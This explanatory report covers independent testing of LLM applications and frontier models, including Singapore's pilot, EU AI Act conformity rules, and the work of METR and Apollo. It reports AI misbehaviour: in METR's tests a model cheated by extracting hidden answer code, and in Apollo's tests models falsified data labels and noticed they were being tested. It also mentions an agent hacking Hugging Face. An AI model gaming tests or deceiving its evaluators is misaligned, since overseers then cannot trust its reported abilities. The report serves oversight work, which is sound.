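After a colonoscopy, a doctor has to decide when the patient should have the next one. The hospital's application reads the examination report and the laboratory's report on any tissue removed. It picks out eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and uses an American medical guideline to recommend a date for the next colonoscopy. The application uses a fine-tuned version of Claude on PAIR, a platform built by a government software team.

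The hospital treated inaccuracy as the main risk, since an error could delay a patient's next examination. It also doubted its existing test, an open-source metric that gave each summary an overall quality score. Such a score may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. The hospital hoped to use the application widely without having staff check every summary, so it needed a test it could trust.

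The testing firm SoftServe replaced the single score with several checks. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how it worked:

1. The hospital and its medical experts prepared the correct answers for about 100 anonymised old reports.
2. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format.
3. A program compared each fact, and then the recommendation, with the experts' answers.
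4. Further checks looked for contradictions. If the application had found no polyps of a certain type, for example, it should not have given a size for the largest one. SoftServe also wrote the guideline as fixed rules, to see whether the recommendation followed from the application's own facts.

The work took around 30 hours. The scores are confidential, so the public does not know how accurate the application was, but the foundation published some observations. Some recommendations had no clear basis in the guideline, and SoftServe's own rules had missed a few unusual cases. More worryingly, the application sometimes got a fact wrong and still gave the right recommendation. This can happen if it counts one small polyp where there were two and the guideline gives the same interval for both. Testing only the recommendation would have missed the error, and a similar error might lead to the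 wrong recommendation for another patient.

The only recorded change is to the prompt, which the hospital edited for the test. The foundation suggested that the application quote the passage behind each fact, so that a doctor can check it quickly, and give a confidence score, so that uncertain cases go to a person. It did not report whether the hospital adopted either suggestion.

A hundred reports are too few to justify removing the human check. Even if the application had made no errors, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 3% on its error rate. A report is also more likely to contain an error when it includes more facts. If the application gets each fact right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right in about 92% of reports (0.99⁸). The foundation accepted that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real ones, and recommended calculating how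 many a future test would need.

The hospital seems to have found the exercise worthwhile. By May 2026 another firm had tested a second application for the hospital, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and doses.

### Whole applications and misleading scores

SoftServe could locate errors because it examined an intermediate step as well as the final answer. The foundation recommends examining intermediate steps more generally, especially for agents. If an agent investigating fraud reaches the wrong conclusion, a tester needs to know whether it searched the wrong account or misread the right one.

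Finding suitable questions was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 tests. Standard benchmarks were little help with a hospital's reports or a company's internal documents, so testers used old records or had a model invent realistic cases. Most tests used only a few hundred cases.

The test of the health chatbot owned by Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The testing firm AIDX used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 artificial ones, many of which tried to trick the chatbot into giving harmful advice. It scored each category from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the chatbot refused an improper request and moved to a safe subject, and 1 meant that it fully complied. The AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. If 975 of 1,000 answers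 score 5 and 25 score 1, the average is 4.9, even though the chatbot has given dangerous help 25 times. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of worst-case answers as well as the average.

### Using one model to grade another

Thirteen or fourteen of the 17 tests (the foundation's report gives both figures) used an LLM as a judge. The tester gives the judge a question, the application's answer and a marking instruction, and the judge returns a score. An LLM judge is much faster than human marking and can assess qualities that fixed rules can't, such as tone.

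The judge makes mistakes too. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. If the judge catches 40 of those but also rejects 38 good answers, it reports 78 failures. That overstates the failure rate by more than half and still misses ten real errors. Testers can estimate both kinds of mistake by having experts mark a sample of the same answers, and most of them compared the judge's verdicts with people's in some way.

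The marking instruction also needs careful wording, because "faithfulness" can mean that the source supports a statement or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a patient's file doesn't mention smoking and the summary calls her a non-smoker, the summary is faithful only in the second sense.

An LLM judge may also favour answers from a model in its own family. Leigh Bates, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, wrote in the pilot report that PwC had not seen this in its tests so far. PwC sells testing tools based on LLM judges, so independent evidence would be useful.

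Human experts were needed throughout. They chose which risks to test, defined a good answer, labelled the test cases, checked the automatic judges and decided what to do about the results. The foundation found that deployers underestimated how much time this would take. At Changi General Hospital, busy specialists found it hard to keep marking new versions. Computing power was cheap by comparison, at about US$221 for the health chatbot.

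Some judgments were difficult even for people. The AI Verify Foundation's *Productivity Co-pilot* (2025) reports that the public safety agency's assistant often drew conclusions that its source documents did not state. If a witness saw two men loading boxes into a van at 3 a.m., a summary that mentions a possible burglary may be helpful, but one that reports a burglary as fact makes a claim the witness's account does not support.

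### From the sandbox to accredited testers

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent "sandbox", which continues to match deployers with testers. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reported that it would also cover agents and be open to regulators who wanted to try out their own testing guidelines. By May 2026 the pilot and sandbox had together supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

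IMDA also wrote a voluntary "starter kit" for testing LLM applications. The first version covered false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. Singapore has since used the kit as a basis for a proposed international standard on benchmarks and red teaming, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for agents after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. Testers using the new kit examine which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026).

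In August 2025, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, began testing AI agents with Google, IMDA and the national cybersecurity agency. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) reports that the trial showed strong potential for automating work and serving citizens, as well as risks to privacy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Google sells agents, so this was not third-party testing, and the favourable findings need confirmation from a tester with less commercial interest in the results.

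Deployers still had to decide which testing firms to trust, and a guest article in the pilot report shows why this is difficult. The co-founder of one testing firm wrote that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, a mistake few buyers would notice. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% confidence requires roughly 92,000 prompts.

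Singapore is accrediting testing firms. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said deployers ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" Md Nur reports in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* that the foundation assesses firms' technical ability, finances and readiness to operate, and compares their work with IMDA's guidelines. The programme opened with a first group of accredited firms in October 2026, five months after Teo announced it, alongside the new kit for agents (AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) covers both).

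Singapore could move faster than Britain partly because its task was narrower. The British market ranges from governance software to audits of an organisation's policies. Singapore accredits firms only for technical testing, and it already had a kit and 30 real tests on which to base its requirements. Britain could also accredit testers of LLM applications without waiting for a whole profession to form.

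### Who pays, and who sees the results

| | British market | Singapore's pilot | Singapore's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The client | The participants or the foundation | The participants or the foundation |
| Who pays the tester | Normally the client | Some testers worked free | The deployer, if there is a fee; state subsidy planned |
| Who sees the results | No duty to publish | Deployer and tester | Deployer and tester, unless they agree to share |
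| Outside check on the tester | Voluntary code and register planned | None beyond joining the pilot | Accreditation available since October 2026 |

The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says the foundation charges nothing to introduce deployers to testers, but warns that testers may be looking for business, especially if they have already done a test for free. A firm that tests for free in the hope of a contract has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting the client. The foundation also planned to pay part of the testing fees for some deployers, with a preference for tests carried out in Singapore.

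Very little stops a deployer in either country from choosing a lenient tester. In the pilot, the public safety agency's tester was Knovel Engineering, which the foundation describes as the agency's "industry partner". The foundation does not explain what the partnership involves, and there is no sign that it affected the test. But it would have made it hard for the agency to cite the result as proof of independent scrutiny.

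Accreditation by the AI Verify Foundation helps a little. It is free, so the foundation does not depend on testers' fees, and it lasts only 12 months, so the foundation can refuse to renew a firm that does poor work. But the criteria Md Nur lists concern competence and stability, with no equivalent of FedRAMP's limits on assessing a vendor the firm has recently advised. The foundation also wants both to grow the testing market and to police it, and these aims may conflict. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*, organisations that buy a product remain responsible for accepting the risk, so a ministry cannot blame the accreditor if a test proves worthless.

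Confidentiality makes lenient testing harder to detect. IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how firms design tests, so they did not ask for the pilot's results. Few companies would have volunteered if a failure might become public, and testers wanted to protect their methods. These are good reasons for secrecy in a voluntary trial of private products, but they are less convincing when a public hospital tests a tool that affects its patients. Britain's digital service published disappointing results for GOV.UK Chat, and a Singaporean public body could publish the number of test cases, the failure rate and what it fixed without revealing the questions.

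The foundation could also check for leniency directly. When a firm applies to renew its accreditation, the foundation could pick a few of the firm's past tests at random, have experts mark the same answers again, and compare the scores. Clients would have to let the foundation see some results, which the sandbox's current terms allow them to refuse.

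## The European Union: legal duties and notified bodies

Independent testing in Britain and Singapore is mostly voluntary, whereas European Union law sets duties for both sellers and users of AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI products by their use and the models inside them by their capabilities. But in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties that affect public authorities. For most public-sector uses, the company that sells a product will also check whether it complies with the Act.

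### When a public use is high-risk

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III to the Act lists the sensitive uses, many of which belong to government.

| Area | High-risk | Probably not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Assessing who qualifies for a benefit or must repay one | Telling residents when an office is open |
| Policing | Judging how reliable evidence is | Drafting a press release |
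| Migration | Helping to examine asylum or visa applications | Checking that a passport is genuine |
| Justice | Helping a judge to interpret the law | Removing names from published judgments |

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A provider can exempt a system on the list if the system only does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for somebody else's assessment. There is no exemption for systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health or behaviour.

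The provider of an LLM that summarises disability claimants' medical records could call the summaries preparatory work, much as a US agency could argue that such a use is not high-impact. If the LLM also scored how likely each claimant was to be exaggerating, that would be profiling, and the system would be high-risk even if an official made every decision. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

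Providers must register exempted systems in an EU database and keep a written assessment that regulators can request. The 2026 amendments slightly weakened the registration duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons for claiming an exemption. A journalist will be able to see which exemption a company claimed, but not why the company thinks it applies.

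A public chatbot like New York's MyCity would usually fall outside the Act's high-risk rules because it answers questions rather than making decisions. Its provider would have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, but the Act has no general requirement that the answers be correct.

### What the authority must do

An authority that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system is used to help make decisions about them. If the system seems dangerous, the authority must stop using it and inform the provider.

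Before first using most Annex III systems, a public body must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how the body will use the system and how often, whom it may affect, what harm it could do them, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to the national regulator, which does not have to approve them.

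The authority then registers its use in the EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Police and migration authorities register in a non-public section. The authority may not use a system that the provider has not registered.

These duties make government use easier to trace, but they leave the testing to the provider. US agencies must test high-impact systems before launch, whereas an EU authority can complete its assessment without testing the LLM on any past cases. In similar situations, it may rely on an assessment the provider already wrote. A careful authority would still run its own test, since the provider probably knows little about that authority's claimants.

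### When the authority becomes the provider

Many agencies will start with a general assistant bought for drafting emails. If a welfare office begins using it to decide claims, the office changes the product's purpose and becomes the provider of a new high-risk system. The office then takes on all the provider's duties, including writing the technical documentation, which it can hardly do without the original company's help.

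*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the company to hand over enough documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. But the company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A company can add this restriction to its terms at no cost, and many presumably will. The welfare office should therefore settle in the contract what help it will get before it pays.

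### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the amending law, they were delayed because technical standards were missing and some member states were slow to set up regulators.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as benefits and policing |
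| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date could matter most to governments. A system already in use when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that introduces an LLM for benefit claims in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Replacing the model inside would arguably be a significant change, but the provider has an incentive to disagree because that would delay its duties.

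Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Regulators presume that a system built to such standards meets the corresponding requirements, so without them a provider has to work out for itself what the law's general wording means in practice.

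### How a provider checks its own product

For every area on the Annex III list except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. For the disability-benefit LLM, it would work as follows:

1. The provider sets up a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data and complaints.
2. It writes technical documentation showing that it has managed the risks, used suitable data, built in logs and human oversight, and achieved an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
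3. It compares its procedures and documents with the Act's requirements and checks that it really developed the product as the documents describe.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules.
5. It registers the system and, once the product is on sale, monitors how well it works.

This is first-party testing, and a CE mark on such a product means its provider considers it compliant. The Act requires the provider to state the product's accuracy in the instructions, which gives the agency a figure to check against its own cases. It sets no minimum accuracy, because no single figure would suit both a benefits tool and a court's research assistant.

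Regulators can demand documents and fine providers for breaches, which gives providers some reason to be honest. But a regulator usually acts after a product is on sale, and a tool that wrongly rejects 2% of claimants may run for a long time before anyone notices a pattern.

### Where outside inspection is compulsory

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to assess products under EU law. Biometric systems, such as those that identify faces or infer emotions, are the only Annex III uses that may need one. The provider can avoid using a notified body by fully applying harmonised standards that cover the requirements, but will have to use one if those standards are still missing in December 2027. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator does the notified body's job, and in many countries this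 will probably be the data protection authority.

The other route is through products that already need outside inspection. If a company sold the colonoscopy tool that Changi General Hospital tested in Singapore, the EU would probably treat it as a medical device, because it recommends when a patient should have the next examination. A notified body for medical devices would then check whether the tool meets the AI requirements too.

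To become a notified body, an organisation applies to a national authority, often with an accreditation certificate. It must be independent of the provider and its competitors, have liability insurance and avoid consultancy that conflicts with its judgments. The Commission and other member states can object to its appointment. The national authority monitors the body and can suspend it or withdraw its status, and the Commission can investigate doubts about its competence. The 2026 law introduced codes for the kinds of AI a body may assess. To assess an emotion-recognition system built on an LLM, for example, a body would need to cover both emotion recognition and generative AI.

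It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated for AI. In 2025, Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states had not yet appointed the authorities that designate these bodies. To avoid a bottleneck, the EU now lets bodies that already inspect products assess the AI inside them, provided the bodies have passed certain checks, including on independence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

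The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, just as a FedRAMP vendor chooses and pays its assessor. The amending law creates a better arrangement for certain systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. The provider still pays but can no longer choose a lenient body. However, so few systems need outside assessment that this arrangement will cover hardly any of the tools that governments buy.

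### The breast-implant scandal

The worst known failure of a notified body involved silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The implants carried a CE mark, but from late 2002 PIP secretly filled many of them with its own unapproved gel. The notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and visited regularly. By the time the fraud came to light in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

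TÜV made eight announced visits to the breast implant manufacturer PIP between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. TÜV did not test the implants. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence from TÜV's auditors. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers and treated TÜV as one of the victims.

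It had still missed a fairly simple clue. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that PIP's stock records would have shown it buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), from the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, notes that PIP bought none in 2004 and that this was in accounts the auditors could see.

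The courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV should have investigated. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records, but must act when evidence suggests a product may not comply. The French courts then had to decide whether such evidence had existed. In 2021 the Aix court held TÜV liable, admitted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total.

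In May 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that the gel purchases and repeated problems in sterilisation and complaint handling had justified an unannounced visit. It also criticised auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary, who had played down the problems they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grown increasingly close to the manufacturer. But the court sent several cases back to the Lyon appeal court, partly because lower courts had contradicted themselves about when TÜV should have noticed. Further rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

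Auditors can therefore be held liable, but in this case that took more than ten years after the fraud came out. A threat that distant may have little effect on an auditor who wants to keep a client this year.

### What the AI Act learned from it

The EU adopted new medical-device rules in 2017. Mezher (2017) reported in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP scandal heavily influenced them. Several of the rules respond directly to what went wrong at PIP, but the AI Act took up only some of them.

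| What went wrong at PIP | Medical-device rules of 2017 | AI Act's own procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier did not test the implants | The body tests samples | The body must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| PIP knew when auditors were coming | Unannounced audits at least every five years | Periodic audits, with no duty to come unannounced |
| Gel purchases did not match production | For the riskiest devices, the body compares materials with output where appropriate | No equivalent check |
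| Auditors grew close to the company | A lead auditor normally stays no more than three years | No rotation rule |

The right to test is the most valuable of these for AI. A notified body can get access to the provider's training and test data and, as a last resort, to the model itself. AI inside medical devices must also meet the stricter medical rules.

The lack of surprise checks is a serious gap, because a software company could easily repeat PIP's trick by submitting one model for assessment and then serving customers a cheaper one. The law requires the provider to report changes that could affect compliance, but a dishonest provider would not report this one. A notified body could detect the switch by sending a few hundred of its original test questions to the live product each month, without warning, and comparing the answers. This would cost very little, and the EU could add it to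 the rules for notified bodies now.

A bigger limitation is that notified bodies will never assess most of the AI that governments use. PIP had to let an inspector in, but the provider of a system that assesses asylum claims doesn't have to unless the system also uses biometrics. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III. Benefits and asylum would be good places to start, because people wrongly refused either one often can't afford a lawyer.

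### Separate rules for general-purpose models

LLMs such as GPT and Gemini come under a different part of the Act, which the AI Office enforces. The Act treats the most powerful models as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, try to make them fail, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

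A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to test each model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators assess it. They may skip the independent assessment if the model is similar to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. They also promise to give outside researchers free access to models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards.

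This goes further than anything the United States or Britain requires. But the developer chooses the evaluator, and developers could come to use the second exception routinely, because few organisations can test a frontier model well. The European Parliament points out that following the code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models.

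The AI Office can also test models itself. If a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or there are signs of a systemic risk, the office can demand access to the model and appoint outside experts to examine it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

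The AI Office has few people to use its powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Britain's AISI has far more experts but, unlike the office, no right of access to models.

The Commission is buying some of the missing expertise. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five cover specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. According to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors will hold workshops on how harm might happen, agree thresholds with the AI Office and build tests that the Commission will keep private.

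*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced that FAR.AI, a research organisation, would lead the weapons lot and assess frontier models as part of it. SecureBio (2026), one of FAR.AI's partners, also has a contract to build biological tests for the US testing centre. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the office prepare the code of practice, will develop the tests on risks to society.

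Taxpayers fund this work, and developers cannot replace the contractors. The same few organisations may test for both the US government and the EU, which saves effort but could lead both to miss the same danger. The contracts average about €1.5 million per lot, which is small compared with AISI's annual budget.

### The Commission's own assistant

The Commission deploys AI as well as regulating it. In October 2024 it began a pilot of GPT@EC, an assistant that lets staff use several LLMs to draft texts, summarise documents and write code.

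These uses are not high-risk, so the Act does not require a rights assessment or a database entry for them. If a department started using the assistant to rank job applicants, both duties would apply once the high-risk rules take effect, because recruitment is listed in Annex III.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, rather than the AI Office, oversees GPT@EC, so the Commission is not policing itself. The Supervisor is an independent EU authority that can fine EU institutions, though by no more than €750,000 for most breaches of the Act. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law and ordered changes. It closed the case in 2025 after the Commission had made them.

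That case was about where personal data went and what Microsoft could do with it. The Commission does not seem to have published any independent test of how often GPT@EC's summaries are wrong, and the AI Act does not require it to commission one.

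## Non-profit and commercial testers, and proposals to license them

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to have independent evaluators assess their most powerful models, but few organisations outside government can do the work. Two of the best known are METR, an American non-profit, and Apollo Research, which became a company in January 2026. Anyone can currently set up as a tester, but several American states want to license private verifiers, and California passed a law to do so in September 2026.

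### METR's money and access

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Most of its tests measure how difficult a task an agent can complete without help, from small code edits to AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free tokens and access to models.

METR says that donations provide nearly all of its income. Its donors include large foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office to advise on loss of control. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

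METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a less strict earlier policy in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, writing that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, though not senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of its funding. She also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. That conflict remains, because a developer can stop METR from testing its next model before release.

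### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon", which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred software tasks six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

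p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs to complete a task, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without its usual safeguards, and access to the model's written reasoning. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's performance depended almost entirely on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

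| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it called none of the three figures a robust measurement.

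METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had given it for other benchmarks. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on evidence from the company whose model was being tested.

GPT-5.4 had shown a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six when human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. A government that quotes a time horizon should therefore also quote the scoring rule.

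METR's results are a limited guide to how well agents would do office work. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Real office work is messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Who can stop METR from publishing

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review was only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had previously said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*,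 that it never meant to claim to have audited anything.

METR got better terms for a larger project early in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The companies decided which private information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

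METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore have left, and readers would have seen only the companies that stayed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It cited its need for good working relationships as a reason for some of these choices.

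METR does criticise developers in public, however. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report that autumn.

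### Apollo Research and commercial testing

Apollo mostly tests for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In its early days, AISI also hired Apollo to develop tests for deception.

Apollo Research's policy on money is almost the opposite of METR's. Apollo argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price for their work, and it generally charges the organisations that commission its evaluations. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, and separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its results, but the published norms do not cover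 whether a client can block a report.

These rules cover the obvious conflicts, but Apollo's business has changed since it wrote them. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, because demand had outgrown what a non-profit could supply. It raised money from investors and set up a product team, which is starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Its first customers will probably be companies that build or use the most advanced agents, so Apollo may end up selling software to a developer whose models it also tests. The 2025 rules do not seem to forbid this, since a product sale is neither a grant nor an investment.

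Apollo has reserved two board seats, current and future, for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. He is the only mission director on a board of three, so the other two directors could still outvote him.

Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, and the firms that worked free in Singapore's pilot have similar conflicts.

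Time is a more immediate problem for Apollo, which had three days to test a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026, and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports the company's conclusion that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way. In February, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

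A tester that admits when it doesn't know is more trustworthy than one that always reaches a conclusion. But a developer can still truthfully announce that Apollo tested its model, and a busy procurement officer may not read the findings.

### Minimum conditions for a useful test

In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, proposed AEF-1, a short standard setting minimum requirements for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Other bodies have since made more detailed proposals, and the biggest disagreements are about access.

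Apollo Research wants "embedded" evaluators who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In November 2026 it announced a pilot at OpenAI in which six evaluators have four months to examine training, testing and internal use, and will publish reports (the notice now appears in *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024)). Four months is a great improvement on three days, but people who spend that long in a company's offices may grow close to its staff, as TÜV's auditors did at PIP.

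The European Commission may require something similar. Its draft rules on evaluating general-purpose models cover access to the weights, the computers that run them, and every level of access the developer's own employees have, according to Future of Life Institute (2026), which supports the change. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more cautious. It recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to its members.

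There is more agreement about what testers should publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default, so that readers can judge a test's quality and other testers can repeat it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of state institutes that includes AISI, also gives guidance for third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

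OpenAI wants evaluation reports to specify the exact system, the claim under test, the budget, and the checks for cheating and refusals. It cites an AISI hacking test in which results improved by up to 59% when the token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million, and were still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable, since a poor setup can make a capable model look weak. But evaluators should say when they have followed a developer's advice, because that advice affects the score.

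Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments. This would weaken the financial link between each developer and its tester, provided that the companies did not also control who received the money. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. Because the Forum is an industry body, the fund would need separate management fairly soon.

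### AVERI and its four levels of assurance

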